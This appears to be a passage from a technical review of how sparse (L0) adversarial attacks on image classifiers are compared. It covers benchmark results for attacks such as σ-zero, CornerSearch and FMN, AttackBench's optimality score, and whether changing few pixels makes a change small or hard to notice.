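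The full success curve plots the success rate at every budget k. A's curve is never below B's, so A is at least as good at any budget. The curves of A and C cross, with A's higher at budgets below 12 and C's equal or higher from 12 upwards, so neither attack is better at every budget.

The curve also shows what the mean measures. If S(k) is the success rate at k and the attack succeeds on every image, then

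mean = Σₖ (1 − S(k)), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

If an image needs 5 changes, the attack fails at the five budgets from 0 to 4, so the image adds 5 to the total before averaging. The mean therefore gives a lot of weight to hard images, such as the fifth one, which accounts for 64 of attack A's 100 changes.

### Mean and median in Croce and Hein's comparison

Croce and Hein compared six attacks on networks they trained for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used the first 1,000 test images from each dataset, left out those the network already misclassified, and measured L0 distance as the number of pixels changed.

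| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST mean | MNIST median | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 mean | CIFAR-10 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocSearchAdv | 91.39% | 17.56 | not given | 97.32% | 38.4 | not given |
| Pointwise | 92.35% | 8.82 | 8 | 100% | 4.63 | 3 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 87.9% | 46.04 | 44 | 100% | 16.55 | 11 |
| SparseFool | 100% | 19.44 | 12 | 100% | 16.10 | 12 |
| JSMA | 99.6% | 83.92 | 46 | 100% | 54.5 | 47 |
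| CornerSearch | 97.38% | 9.21 | 7 | 99.56% | 2.75 | 2 |

They ran every attack except LocSearchAdv, a black-box search whose code and models were not available. Its figures come from its own paper and were measured on other networks of the same design. They used the CleverHans library for the Carlini-Wagner attack and JSMA, and wrote their own version of SparseFool. They used the Foolbox library for the pointwise attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and restores pixels.

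On CIFAR-10, SparseFool changes 0.45 fewer pixels on average than the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the Carlini-Wagner attack has the lower median. Both succeeded on every image, so the rankings don't differ because failed attacks were left out of the scores. The Carlini-Wagner attack must have needed fewer changes on typical images and many more on some hard ones. If the standard deviation of each attack's results is about equal to their mean, as is common for such counts, each mean has a standard error of about 0.5 pixels, so another sample of images might well reverse the order of the means.

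The pointwise attack and CornerSearch also swap places on MNIST, this time probably because of failures. The pointwise attack has the lower mean, 8.82 changes against 9.21, but it fails on three times as many images. To compare the two at the pointwise attack's success rate of 92.35%, we can remove the 5% of images on which CornerSearch succeeded with the most changes. If those images needed more than about 16.4 changes on average, CornerSearch's mean on the rest is below 8.82. This is very likely, since they are its hardest successes and its mean over all successes is only 9.21.

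Croce and Hein also compared CornerSearch with SparseFool on 89 photographs from a simplified version of ImageNet. CornerSearch changed a mean of 106.7 pixels, against 143.2 for SparseFool, but its mean leaves out six images on which it failed after trying up to 1,000 pixels. If we count each failure as 1,000 changes, CornerSearch's mean rises to about 167, which is higher than SparseFool's. CornerSearch still has the lower median, at 50 pixels against 101.

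### Why the Carlini-Wagner result is so high

Croce and Hein report a mean of 46.04 changes for the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, far above the original paper's 8.5 for the easiest target and 33 for the hardest. They accept any wrong label, so on the same network a good search would need no more changes than for the easiest target. They don't explain the difference.

CornerSearch fooled their network with a median of 7 pixels, so most of the images have adversarial examples with far fewer changed pixels than the Carlini-Wagner attack found. Their network may be harder to fool than Carlini and Wagner's, but that can't be the main reason the Carlini-Wagner attack changed so many pixels.

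The success rate also suggests that the search worked poorly. This attack fails only if its first stage fails. That stage is an L2 attack that may change the whole image, so an adversarial example always exists, since the attacker could replace the image with a picture of another digit. Carlini and Wagner's own runs always succeeded, while the library version failed on 12.1% of images. Unsuitable settings or a fault in the implementation could have caused both the failures and the high counts.

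This weakens one of the few independent comparisons of the Carlini-Wagner attack with JSMA. On MNIST, their medians are almost equal, at 44 and 46, although their means are far apart. If the medians cover only successes, counting failures as infinite would raise the Carlini-Wagner median, possibly above JSMA's. On CIFAR-10, where both attacks always succeeded, the Carlini-Wagner attack has a much lower median and mean.

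### The σ-zero comparison

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with 11 other attacks on 18 networks, making almost 450 comparisons. They label the two MNIST networks M1 and M2, the ten CIFAR-10 networks C1 to C10, and the six ImageNet networks I1 to I6. They used the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and 1,000 ImageNet images. They ran each attack for 1,000 steps with its default settings.

The next table gives median L0 distances. For colour images, these distances count channel values. VFGA, the voting folded Gaussian attack, adds random noise to selected inputs. The Brendel-Bethge column is for runs that were given a starting image.

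| Network | σ-zero | Brendel-Bethge | FMN | VFGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 16 | 19 | 29 | 27 |
| M2 | 9 | 89 | 24 | 57 |
| C1 | 11 | 16 | 26 | 24 |
| C2 | 15 | 17 | 33 | 34 |
| C3 | 32 | 34 | 52 | 51 |
| C4 | 20 | 22 | 34 | 28 |
| I1 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 14 |
| I4 | 23 | 31 | 58 | 66 |

σ-zero has the lowest median in every row, although its lead over Brendel-Bethge is only two changes on C2, C3 and C4. It also has the highest success rate at both 24 and 50 changes on all eight networks.

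The order of the other attacks is less stable. On M1, VFGA has a better median than FMN and succeeds on more images at 24 changes (43.58% against 35.90%). FMN catches up on the harder images and leads at 50 changes, with 93.74% against 82.42%.

Two attacks can also have the same median but very different reliability. On C2, FMN and the Brendel-Bethge attack without a supplied start both have a median of 33, but FMN eventually succeeds on every image, while Brendel-Bethge fails on 41%. The median can't show this difference because Brendel-Bethge fails on fewer than half of the images.

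An attack with a worse median can still be better at small budgets. On C7, SparseFool's median is 3,039 changes, compared with 398 for the elastic-net attack. But with at most 50 changes, SparseFool succeeds on 40.86% of images and the elastic-net attack on 11.14%.

### Images the network already gets wrong

Unlike Croce and Hein, Cinà and colleagues include images that the network misclassifies before any attack and count them as successes with zero changes. Every attack's success rate therefore starts at the network's ordinary error rate, which is 10.31% on C1. PDPGD, an attack that minimises a relaxed version of the L0 distance, scored exactly 10.31% at both 24 and 50 changes when it had only 100 steps, which means it fooled the network on no additional images within either budget.

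Subtracting these images also shows how badly the Brendel-Bethge attack did when Cinà and colleagues ran it without a starting image. Its success rate on C1 was 14.70%, but it fooled the network on only about one in twenty of the images it had to attack. When given a starting image, it had the second-lowest median on C1, so the low success rate was due to how it started, not how well it searched afterwards.

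If a network misclassifies at least half of the test images before any attack, every attack has a median of zero, so the median can't distinguish between them. Every attack has a median of zero on I5 and I6, although the accuracies listed for these networks imply that they misclassify only 44% and 36% of the images. The success rates still differ, and at 24 changes on I5 they are 85.1% for σ-zero and 56.6% for the elastic-net attack.

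### Cost can change the order

An attack that runs longer usually finds smaller changes, so a fair ranking has to account for how much computation each attack uses. The usual measure is the number of queries to the network. A forward pass computes the network's output and a backward pass computes the gradient. If each counts as one query, a gradient attack that does both at every step uses 2,000 queries in 1,000 steps.

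When Cinà and colleagues reduced every attack to 100 steps, Brendel-Bethge with a supplied start had a lower median than σ-zero on seven of the 18 networks. On C3, for example, its median was 37 changes and σ-zero's was 43. With 1,000 steps, it did not have a lower median than σ-zero on any of the networks.

Giving every attack more steps can also lower σ-zero's rank. On C1 with a budget of 24, σ-zero succeeded on 77.08% of images after 1,000 steps, and Sparse-RS on 72.51% after 2,000. Sparse-RS's random search was slower but kept improving for longer, and with five times as many steps for each attack it led by 82.94% to 80.91%.

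PDPGD gains even more from a longer run. On C1, its median fell from 2,421 changes after 100 steps to 63 after 1,000, while FMN's fell only from 27 to 26. PDPGD is worse than FMN at both lengths, but a study with only short runs would make it look useless.

Query counts leave out computation outside the network. On I1, σ-zero and Brendel-Bethge both used about 2,000 queries per image, but σ-zero took 1.18 seconds and Brendel-Bethge almost four minutes. Memory can matter too. On C1, VFGA used fewer queries than σ-zero and ran slightly faster, but it needed 11.71 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 1.53 for σ-zero. On ImageNet, VFGA needed more than the 40 gigabytes available, so Cinà and colleagues had to process fewer images at once.

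Researchers also disagree about how to count queries. Cinà and colleagues give Sparse-RS, which uses only forward passes, twice as many steps as gradient attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts a backward pass as two forward passes, because it takes more computation. A gradient attack's step, which has one forward and one backward pass, then counts as three forward passes, so Sparse-RS should get three times as many steps.

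### Comparing minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks

A minimum-norm attack gives a full success curve in one run, while a fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each budget k because each run gives only one point on the curve. Researchers can compare the two types on equal terms by giving both a fixed budget or by making both search for the fewest changes.

Cinà and colleagues took the first approach for Sparse-RS, PGD-L0 and two variants of Sparse-PGD. They ran each attack separately at each budget and used the version of σ-zero that stops early. Running the attacks separately favors the fixed-budget attacks, because they can use all their steps at every k.

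They report that σ-zero won in 17 of 18 configurations. The exception was C4, where one variant of Sparse-PGD did slightly better at every budget.

| Budget on C4, in channel values | σ-zero | Sparse-PGD, unprojected |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 55.69% | 55.89% |
| 50 | 82.72% | 84.64% |
| 100 | 99.07% | 99.56% |

Despite its 17 wins, σ-zero lost to another attack at one of the three budgets on M2, C5, C7 and C10, always by less than one percentage point. Its lead on ImageNet was much larger. With 100 changes on I4, it succeeded on 78.8% of images, compared with 66.3% for the best competitor.

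The second approach is to search over budgets. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) starts each fixed-budget L0 attack at 100 changes. It halves the budget after a success and doubles it after a failure until it has one budget that works and one that doesn't, then narrows the gap by binary search. If an attack can fool the network with 30 changes but not 29, the search tries budgets of 100, 50, 25, 37, 31, 28, 29 and 30.

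The benchmark allows ten such runs, which share the limit of 2,000 queries that applies to every attack. A fixed-budget attack therefore gets only about 200 queries at each budget, while a minimum-norm attack can use all 2,000 in a single search. This puts fixed-budget attacks at a disadvantage, but one run this way still came first in the benchmark's L1 comparison on ImageNet.

### AttackBench and the optimality score

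AttackBench is a common test for gradient attacks. It covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. It wraps each network in code that counts queries. Once an attack reaches the query limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can't make further progress. AttackBench also records the best adversarial example each attack finds, because some attacks return their last image even if an earlier one was better.

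Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary of the benchmark, object to ranking attacks at one budget because an attack may do well there and poorly elsewhere. AttackBench instead compares each attack's whole curve with a reference built from the best result any attack found on each image. Let dᵢ be an attack's L0 distance on image i, or infinity if it fails, and let dᵢ* be the smallest distance any tested attack found. If K is the largest of the dᵢ*, the optimality score is equivalent to

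score = Σᵢ (K − min(dᵢ, K)) / Σᵢ (K − dᵢ*)

where both sums cover the images that the network classifies correctly. An attack scores 1 if it matches the best known result on every image, and 0 if it never succeeds with fewer than K changes.

In the example with three attacks, the best results on the five images are 3, 5, 8, 14 and 40, so K is 40. The denominator is 37 + 35 + 32 + 26 + 0 = 130. Attack A scores 124/130, or 95%, while C scores 90% and B scores 78%. Failing on two of the five images no longer puts B in first place, but its score is still fairly high.

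The score also depends on the hardest image. Suppose we add a sixth image on which A and C both need 1,000 changes and B fails. K rises from 40 to 1,000, and A now scores 99.4% and C 99.7%. C overtakes A, even though they tie on the new image, because A's result of 64 changes counted as only 40 under the old K and now counts in full.

The reference distances are upper bounds on the true minimum distances, so a score near 100% shows only that an attack rarely does worse than the others in the benchmark. Adding a better attack later would lower the score.

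### The benchmark's L0 ranking

Cinà and colleagues average each attack's optimality score over the networks for each dataset. On CIFAR-10, the L0 ranking is as follows.

| Attack | Average score | Lowest and highest on one network |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 98.4% | 96.7% to 99.8% |
| FMN | 85.3% | 78.4% to 92.8% |
| VFGA | 80.2% | 66.9% to 94.3% |
| PGD-L0 | 66.7% | 42.6% to 91.0% |
| PDPGD | 39.3% | 14.5% to 58.5% |

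σ-zero came first on all five networks. FMN's second place is less secure. On a network trained to allow certificates, it scored 84.5%, behind VFGA with 94.3% and PGD-L0 with 86.9%, and failed on 6.4% of images.

On ImageNet, σ-zero scored 99.8% and FMN came second, followed by VFGA with 71.2%. PDPGD (53.6%) and PGD-L0 (39.2%) swapped places. The formula counts input values, which puts PGD-L0 at a disadvantage on colour images because it changes whole pixels, each containing three values.

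The ranking covers only these five attacks, so it doesn't show how JSMA, the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack, Brendel-Bethge, Sparse-PGD or Sparse-RS would compare. With so few attacks, the L0 reference is also weaker than the total of 102 implementations suggests. The benchmark shares three authors with the σ-zero paper and three with the FMN paper. Its code is public, so others can check the results or add attacks.

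Earlier results only partly agree with AttackBench, which ranks FMN above PDPGD on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When Croce and colleagues tested Sparse-RS, they also ran both attacks on two undefended ImageNet networks, with a limit of 50 changed channel values. PDPGD raised the error rates to 89.6% and 87.2%, and FMN to 83.8% and 77.6%. On two CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 24, FMN did better. The two studies used different networks and scores, which could explain part of the disagreement, as could PDPGD's strong dependence on the number of steps.

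### Different programs for the same attack

Two implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. In AttackBench's L1 comparison on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD, an attack that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. The ART version used five random starting points by default instead of one, which left few queries for trying smaller perturbation budgets.

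More restarts might have helped ART's version in a test without a query limit. The low score therefore applies to its default settings under this limit, and a user could improve it by changing one number. In other cases the original code scored lower. On ImageNet, AdvLib's version of APGD scored 95.9% for L2, while the original scored 36.2%. The two used different loss functions.

For L0, the two working versions of FMN had similar average scores on CIFAR-10, 85.3% and 84.0%, but a third version, in Foolbox, crashed. The original Brendel-Bethge code also crashed if it failed to find a starting point for even one image in a batch. An attack's published score may therefore reflect a programming error or a default setting more than the method.

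### When "sparser" does not mean fewer changes

Some researchers rank attacks by other measures of sparsity, which describe how unevenly an attack distributes its changes. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, use two of them. One is the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality. The other is the Hoyer measure, which for N input values is

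(√N − L1/L2) / (√N − 1)

where L1 and L2 are the two distances of the change. Both measures are high when a few inputs account for most of the total change. Here are two ways to alter an image with 100 values.

| Alteration | L0 distance | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change 10 values by 0.5 | 10 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Change 2 values by 0.9 and the other 98 by 0.001 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The second alteration changes ten times as many values, yet it scores as sparser on both other measures because the 98 tiny changes add almost nothing to the total.

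Duhme and colleagues report such a reversal for the two near-L1 attacks, L1-APGD and AFW (the p = 1.01 attack). L1-APGD's perturbations were sparser than AFW's by the Gini and Hoyer measures but changed more pixels on most networks.

The evidence for the first half of this finding is inconsistent. An earlier passage about the same graph describes L1-APGD's changes as noticeably less sparse than AFW's. The L0 result doesn't depend on that passage, and the table above shows that the measures can disagree in principle, so an attack described as "sparser" may have a higher L0 distance.

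### A newer ranking by pixel count

In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared its own attack, GRS, with σ-zero, PGD-L0 and the sparse-AutoAttack combination. The comparison covers 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet, with fixed budgets counted in pixels. An attack's score is the share of images it fails to break.

GRS beat sparse-AutoAttack or came within one percentage point of it in 17 of the 18 settings. Its lead was statistically significant in eight settings. It used three units of computation per image, while sparse-AutoAttack used up to seven.

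The paper checks significance with McNemar's test, which uses only the images that one attack breaks and the other doesn't. Suppose GRS breaks 30 images that the combination doesn't, and the combination breaks 12 that GRS doesn't. If the two attacks were equally strong, each of these 42 images would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. Because the test compares results image by image, it can detect a difference that would be uncertain from two separate averages.

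σ-zero did much worse here than in its developers' own study. On the CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks built to resist attack, σ-zero and PGD-L0 left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images unbroken as sparse-AutoAttack did. In the earlier study, σ-zero had beaten each member of that combination on most networks.

These results don't contradict each other. A combination of attacks counts an image as broken if any member breaks it, so it can beat an attack that is stronger than any of its members. The new study also counts pixels, which suits Sparse-PGD better than σ-zero. Sparse-AutoAttack ran each member for 10,000 steps, compared with 1,000 or 2,000 in the main σ-zero tests.

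## Whether few changed pixels make a small or realistic change

Ranking attacks by L0 distance counts fewer changed pixels as a smaller change. "Smaller" could mean that people still see the original content, that they don't notice the change, or that a real attacker or fault could cause it. An alteration can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. Here are five ways to alter a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

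| Alteration | Pixels changed | Same content? | Noticeable? | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bright pixel in a clear sky | 1 | Yes | Yes | A faulty camera |
| Every pixel one level brighter | 50,176 | Yes | No | Slightly different exposure |
| The whole image shifted by one pixel | Nearly all, if the scene is detailed | Yes | No | A tiny camera movement |
| A 10 × 10 sticker | 100 | Depends on what it covers | Yes | One person with a sticker |
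| 100 scattered specks | 100 | Usually | Yes | Many separate faults, or access to the file |

A single bright pixel has the smallest possible L0 distance but is easy to see, while a slight change in exposure that alters every pixel has the largest and is invisible. If an attacker raised some pixels by one level and lowered others in a chosen pattern, the result would be just as hard to see, but a change in exposure could not have produced it.

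*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives small shifts and rotations as examples of barely visible changes that produce large distances. The L0 distance produced by a shift also depends on the picture. If a black image contains a vertical white line one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moving the line one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels, but moving it one pixel down changes only 2. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out that networks trained to resist small changes to every pixel can still fail on slightly rotated or shifted images.

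### Whether people still see the original

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, which introduced the saliency-map attack, Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They showed the participants MNIST images and asked whether each was a digit and, if so, which one.

| Images | Recognised as a digit | Correct digit |
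|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Less than 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% changed | Not stated | 71% |

The first row comes from 74 people and 222 images, and the other two from 184 people and 1,707 images. A further 203 people saw 5,355 images in which the size of each change varied. They read the changed digits about as well as the originals when no pixel changed by more than 0.7, and slightly less well when pixels changed by the full amount. The three groups add up to 461 people, not 349. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but some people may have taken part more than once.

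For an MNIST digit, 14.29% of the pixels is 112, and the attack changed only about 32 on average when it succeeded. Most of its adversarial examples were therefore still readable. The study doesn't show at what point people start to misread digits, because its last group combines all digits with 14.29% to 100% of their pixels changed.

Papernot and colleagues also conclude that humans "cannot perceive the perturbation", but neither of their questions tested this, because someone who sees a 7 covered in white specks can answer both correctly.

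The thresholds also apply only to digits. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) cites the study for the claim that 90% of people can still recognise images with up to 112 changed pixels on MNIST and 146 on CIFAR-10. But the participants saw no CIFAR-10 pictures. The second number comes from taking the MNIST proportion, 112 of 784 pixels or 14.29%, and applying it to the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image.

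The saliency-map attack also chooses pixels for their effect on a network. An attacker can change what people see by altering fewer pixels than the saliency-map attack does on average. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, took MNIST digits and looked for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They grouped the differences between the two images into clusters and copied only some of them into the original. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

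Forty people then classified these images, mixed with unaltered ones. For 55 of the 100 altered images, at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit. These 55 alterations changed 25.9 pixels on average, or 3.3% of the image. A limit of 112 pixels therefore doesn't guarantee that the content stays the same, even though most people in the earlier study could read the digits at that limit.

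This creates a problem for defences. If a certificate guarantees that a network will still classify the 3 as a 3 after an attacker changes up to 20 pixels, the network must also classify the 5 as a 3. Tramèr and colleagues measured this effect on images that people had relabelled. An undefended network gave the new label for 80% of them, while a network designed to resist sparse changes did so for only 38%.

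Replacing L0 with a better distance is hard. Under an ideal distance, every image with the same content as the original would be closer to it than any image with different content. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. This is because a computer with the distance and one labelled example of each class could label any new image correctly by finding the closest example.

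### Whether people notice the change

Modas and colleagues describe the sparsest changes made by their attack, SparseFool, as either imperceptible or sparse enough to be negligible, and say that the noise can become quite visible as the number of changed pixels grows. They are relying on their own judgement of example images. Being imperceptible is also different from being negligible, since a viewer may see a speck and consider it unimportant.

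Croce and Hein use one photograph to show that changing fewer pixels can make a more visible difference. Changing 0.04% of the pixels, with no limit on the size of each change, left clearly visible dots. Changing 2.7%, nearly 70 times as many, produced no visible difference when they adapted the size of each change to the pixel's surroundings.

Tests with viewers also give little support for using L0 to measure visibility. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that no Lp distance fits human perception for any p from 0 to infinity. It extended an experiment from *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018), which had tested only L0, L2 and L∞. Three common alternatives to Lp distances also failed to fit, including structural similarity (which compares local patterns of brightness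 and contrast) and a distance based on a neural network's internal representation of the images.

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, also reject L0, L2 and L∞ as measures of how similar images look to people. They collected people's ratings of adversarial images and used them to test fifteen possible replacements.

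### Limiting the size of each change

The simplest way to make sparse changes less visible is to limit how much any pixel value may change. This combines a limit on L0 with one on L∞, but a strict L∞ limit can force the attack to change more pixels. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that, for SparseFool on 100 ImageNet photographs, loosening the L∞ limit let the attack change fewer pixels until the limit reached about 25 brightness levels. Loosening it further made almost no difference.

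Limiting the size of the changes can mean changing more pixels. Heshmati and colleagues built a version of their ATOS attack that penalises the largest change as well as the number of changed pixels. The table gives their results for untargeted attacks, all of which succeeded on every image.

| Network | Pixels changed, any size | Pixels changed, with penalty | Average largest change, with penalty |
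|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 network | 6 | 48 | 0.032 (8 levels) |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 98 | 739 | 0.019 (5 levels) |
| ViT-s16, ImageNet | 211 | 459 | 0.021 (5 levels) |

On the first two networks, attacks had to change about eight times as many pixels to keep the changes faint. An attack designed to be hard to see would therefore rank poorly by L0 distance alone.

Croce and Hein object to using the same limit everywhere in an image. People notice a slight change in a clear sky but may miss a much larger one in gravel. A single limit has to be small enough to hide changes in the sky, so it restricts the attack more than necessary in the gravel. With a limit of 0.05 on ImageNet and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, they could still see some of the changes.

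Their solution is to give each pixel its own limit. For channel j of pixel i, they compute the standard deviation of three values, those of the pixel and its left and right neighbours. They do the same with the neighbours above and below, take the smaller of the two results, and call its square root σᵢⱼ. The altered value must have the form

yᵢⱼ = (1 + λᵢσᵢⱼ) · xᵢⱼ, with −κ ≤ λᵢ ≤ κ

where κ sets the overall strength of the attack. Suppose a channel has a value of 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.09 horizontally and 0.16 vertically. Then σ is √0.09 = 0.3, and with κ = 0.4 the value can change by up to 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06, or about 15 brightness levels.

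In a perfectly even sky, σ is zero and the attack can't change any pixels. The same is true along a clean horizontal or vertical edge, where the colour doesn't vary in one of the two directions. All three channels share the same λᵢ, so the attack mostly makes a pixel lighter or darker without changing its hue.

These limits make the attack much less successful. Croce and Hein report success rates of 50% to 70% on ordinary networks. The next table gives robust accuracy, so a higher number means the attack did worse. Croce and Hein allowed more changed pixels when they used the local limits.

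| Dataset and attack | Pixels allowed, no size limit | Robust accuracy | Pixels allowed, local limits | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD-L0 | 15 | 3.6% | 50 | 49.2% |
| MNIST, CornerSearch | 15 | 9.2% | 50 | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-L0 | 10 | 7.0% | 100 | 27.6% |
| CIFAR-10, CornerSearch | 10 | 2.2% | 100 | 52.4% |

On CIFAR-10, changing ten times as many pixels didn't make up for limits on the values they could take. Croce and Hein claim that the changes are invisible, but they support this with example images, some enlarged, rather than a test with viewers.

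A network that is better than another at resisting visible specks can also be worse at resisting hidden changes. Croce and Hein trained one CIFAR-10 network on sparse changes of any size and another on locally limited ones. They tested both with the two versions of PGD, using the same budgets as in the table. The first network had a robust accuracy of 54.8% against changes of any size and 34.6% against limited ones. The second had 6.0% against changes of any size and 62.8% against limited ones, so a test with only unrestricted L0 attacks would have missed its robustness to limited changes.

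### Grouping the changes

A sticker and a set of scattered specks can have the same L0 distance, but a person can apply the sticker in one step. Group-sparse attacks therefore favour changes that lie close together. ATOS does this by counting overlapping square blocks instead of pixels.

With 4 × 4 blocks at every possible position, a pixel away from the border belongs to 16 blocks. Changing two distant pixels therefore affects 32 blocks, while changing two adjacent pixels affects only 20. Changing a 2 × 2 patch affects 25 blocks, compared with 64 for four distant pixels. So the attack can lower its total by extending an existing patch instead of starting a new one.

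Heshmati and colleagues compared this version with GSE, an earlier group-sparse attack. To measure how spread out the changes were, they counted the 8 × 8 blocks that contained any change. These are their untargeted results.

| Network and attack | Success rate | Pixels changed | Blocks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ATOS with groups | 100% | 15 | 146 |
| CIFAR-10, GSE | 98.6% | 29 | 150 |
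| ResNet152, ATOS with groups | 100% | 666 | 998 |
| ResNet152, GSE | 98.4% | 558 | 1,392 |

On ResNet152, ATOS changed more pixels than GSE but affected fewer blocks, so the two counts rank the attacks differently. The grouped version of ATOS changed more pixels than the version that minimises them, 15 rather than 6 on CIFAR-10 and 666 rather than 98 on ResNet152. An attacker who can change only a few patches might still prefer the grouped version.

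A compact patch that works in an image file may not work as a real sticker. ATOS picks exact colours for one fixed image, but a sticker's appearance on camera changes with the angle and light. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* lists stickers, fake eyeglasses and 3D-printed objects among the attacks that are hard even to specify mathematically.

### Whether a computer notices the change

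A change that people overlook may still be easy for software to find. Papernot and colleagues added up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and found that the total was always higher for their altered digits than for the originals. A white pixel on a black background adds 4 to this total, because it differs by 1 from each of its four neighbours. A hundred separate white pixels add 400, but a white 10 × 10 square adds only 40, because only its edge pixels differ from their neighbours. Papernot and colleagues warn that this check may not work in other settings.

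*USAD* tests a more general detector, which compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones. The detector measures how spread out the images are in the classifier's internal representation and how far each one moves there when it adds random noise. To decide whether the two sets differ, it repeatedly shuffles the images between them and checks whether the original difference is unusually large. The threshold allows a false alarm on 5% of clean batches.

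The detector achieved the near-perfect results mentioned earlier, on images with 10 to 100 changed pixels, under favourable conditions. Each batch contained 50 CIFAR-10 images, all altered with Sparse-PGD, and the attack was not designed to evade the detector.

Other experiments in *USAD* show how much these conditions affect detection, although they use attacks that change every pixel by up to 4 levels. In batches of 50 images, the detection rate fell from 90% when 60% of the images were clean to 35% when 80% were clean. An attack designed to fool the detector as well lowered the rate from 100% to 81.8% for batches of ten, but had almost no effect for batches of 20 or more.

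In a separate test on 65 videos, the detector caught 81.5% of sparse attacks, using clips of 40 frames, with no false alarms.

These detection rates don't measure how visible the changes are. In the experiment with faint changes to every pixel, the detector flagged every batch of 50 images that were all adversarial. It also flagged batches of images with a few drastic changes. The detector tests a whole batch at once, so an alarm doesn't identify which images an attacker altered. A harmless change in the kind of images coming in can also trigger an alarm.

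### When counting is the natural cost

For some attackers, the number of inputs changed matters more than how the change looks to a person. The attacker in the earlier example controls three factory sensors, so the L0 distance is at most three and directly describes the attacker's power.

Papernot and colleagues similarly argue that, for malware, changing fewer features makes attacks much easier, because program files are harder to alter than images. An attacker can brighten a pixel without ruining a photograph, but a careless edit can stop a program from running, so making fewer edits usually takes less work.

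Some edits to malware may be harder than others. Adding an unused piece of text to the program is easy, while removing a function it needs may be impossible. L0 counts each as one change if each affects one feature. A single edit can also change several features at once, such as the file's size and the number of functions it contains. A weighted count that gives difficult edits more weight and rules out impossible ones would better reflect what an attacker can do.

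*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* argues that changing several pixels is easier for a black-box attacker than changing nearly all of them. That may be true for an attacker who has to mark a real object, but one who can edit the image file can change every pixel with one line of code.

Croce and Hein motivate L0 attacks partly by pixel failure, and consider small changes to every pixel unrealistic. However, pixels fail regardless of the effect on the network, while an attack searches for the most harmful locations and colours. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network fails only if one particular pixel out of 1,024 turns white. The minimum distance is 1, but a single pixel stuck at white in a random place has only about a 0.1% chance of causing the error. To estimate the danger from faults, engineers would have to test random failures of the kind their cameras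 produce.

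## What follows when one attack needs fewer changes than another

When a new attack needs fewer changes than earlier ones, its developers often recommend it for testing defences, as Carlini and Wagner did. The recommendation rests on three premises: the attacks performed the same task, each ran at its best, and the tested networks are typical of others. If all three are true, the new attack seems to be stronger, and therefore the right one for testing a defence.

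If attack A fools a network with 10 changes and attack B needs 15, A's lower count can support several conclusions, some of which need much more evidence than others.

| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| A gives a tighter upper bound on the minimum distance for these images | The altered images fool the network, and the counts are correct |
| A is the better attack on these networks | Both attacks performed the same task, and each ran at its best |
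| A is the better attack in general | The tested networks are also typical of others |
| A network that A fails to fool is robust | No adversarial example exists within the budget |

Anyone can check the tighter bound by counting the changed values and running the classifier, without having to trust either attack. The bound holds even if B ran with badly chosen settings. B may still give the better bound on another image, so *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running many attacks and reporting the best result for each image. For example, if A fools images 1 to 60 out of 100 and B fools images 41 to 100, each attack fools only 60 images, but together they fool all 100.

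### Performing the same task

If two attacks have the same images, network, counting unit and goal, any difference in the number of changes they need comes from how they search and how long they run. The main objection to comparing these counts is that people often take them from separate papers, where the tasks differ.

Counts from different datasets are not comparable. Zhong and Liu allow 20 changed pixels on CIFAR-10, 200 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and 600 on traffic signs. With these budgets, their strongest attack fools undefended networks on nearly every image in all three datasets. The traffic-sign budget is the largest in pixels, but the CIFAR-10 budget is the largest as a share of the image, at 2% compared with 0.4% for ImageNet and 1.2% for traffic signs. Neither ranking is good evidence of which network is hardest to fool, because the datasets also differ in their classes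 and Zhong and Liu chose the budgets themselves.

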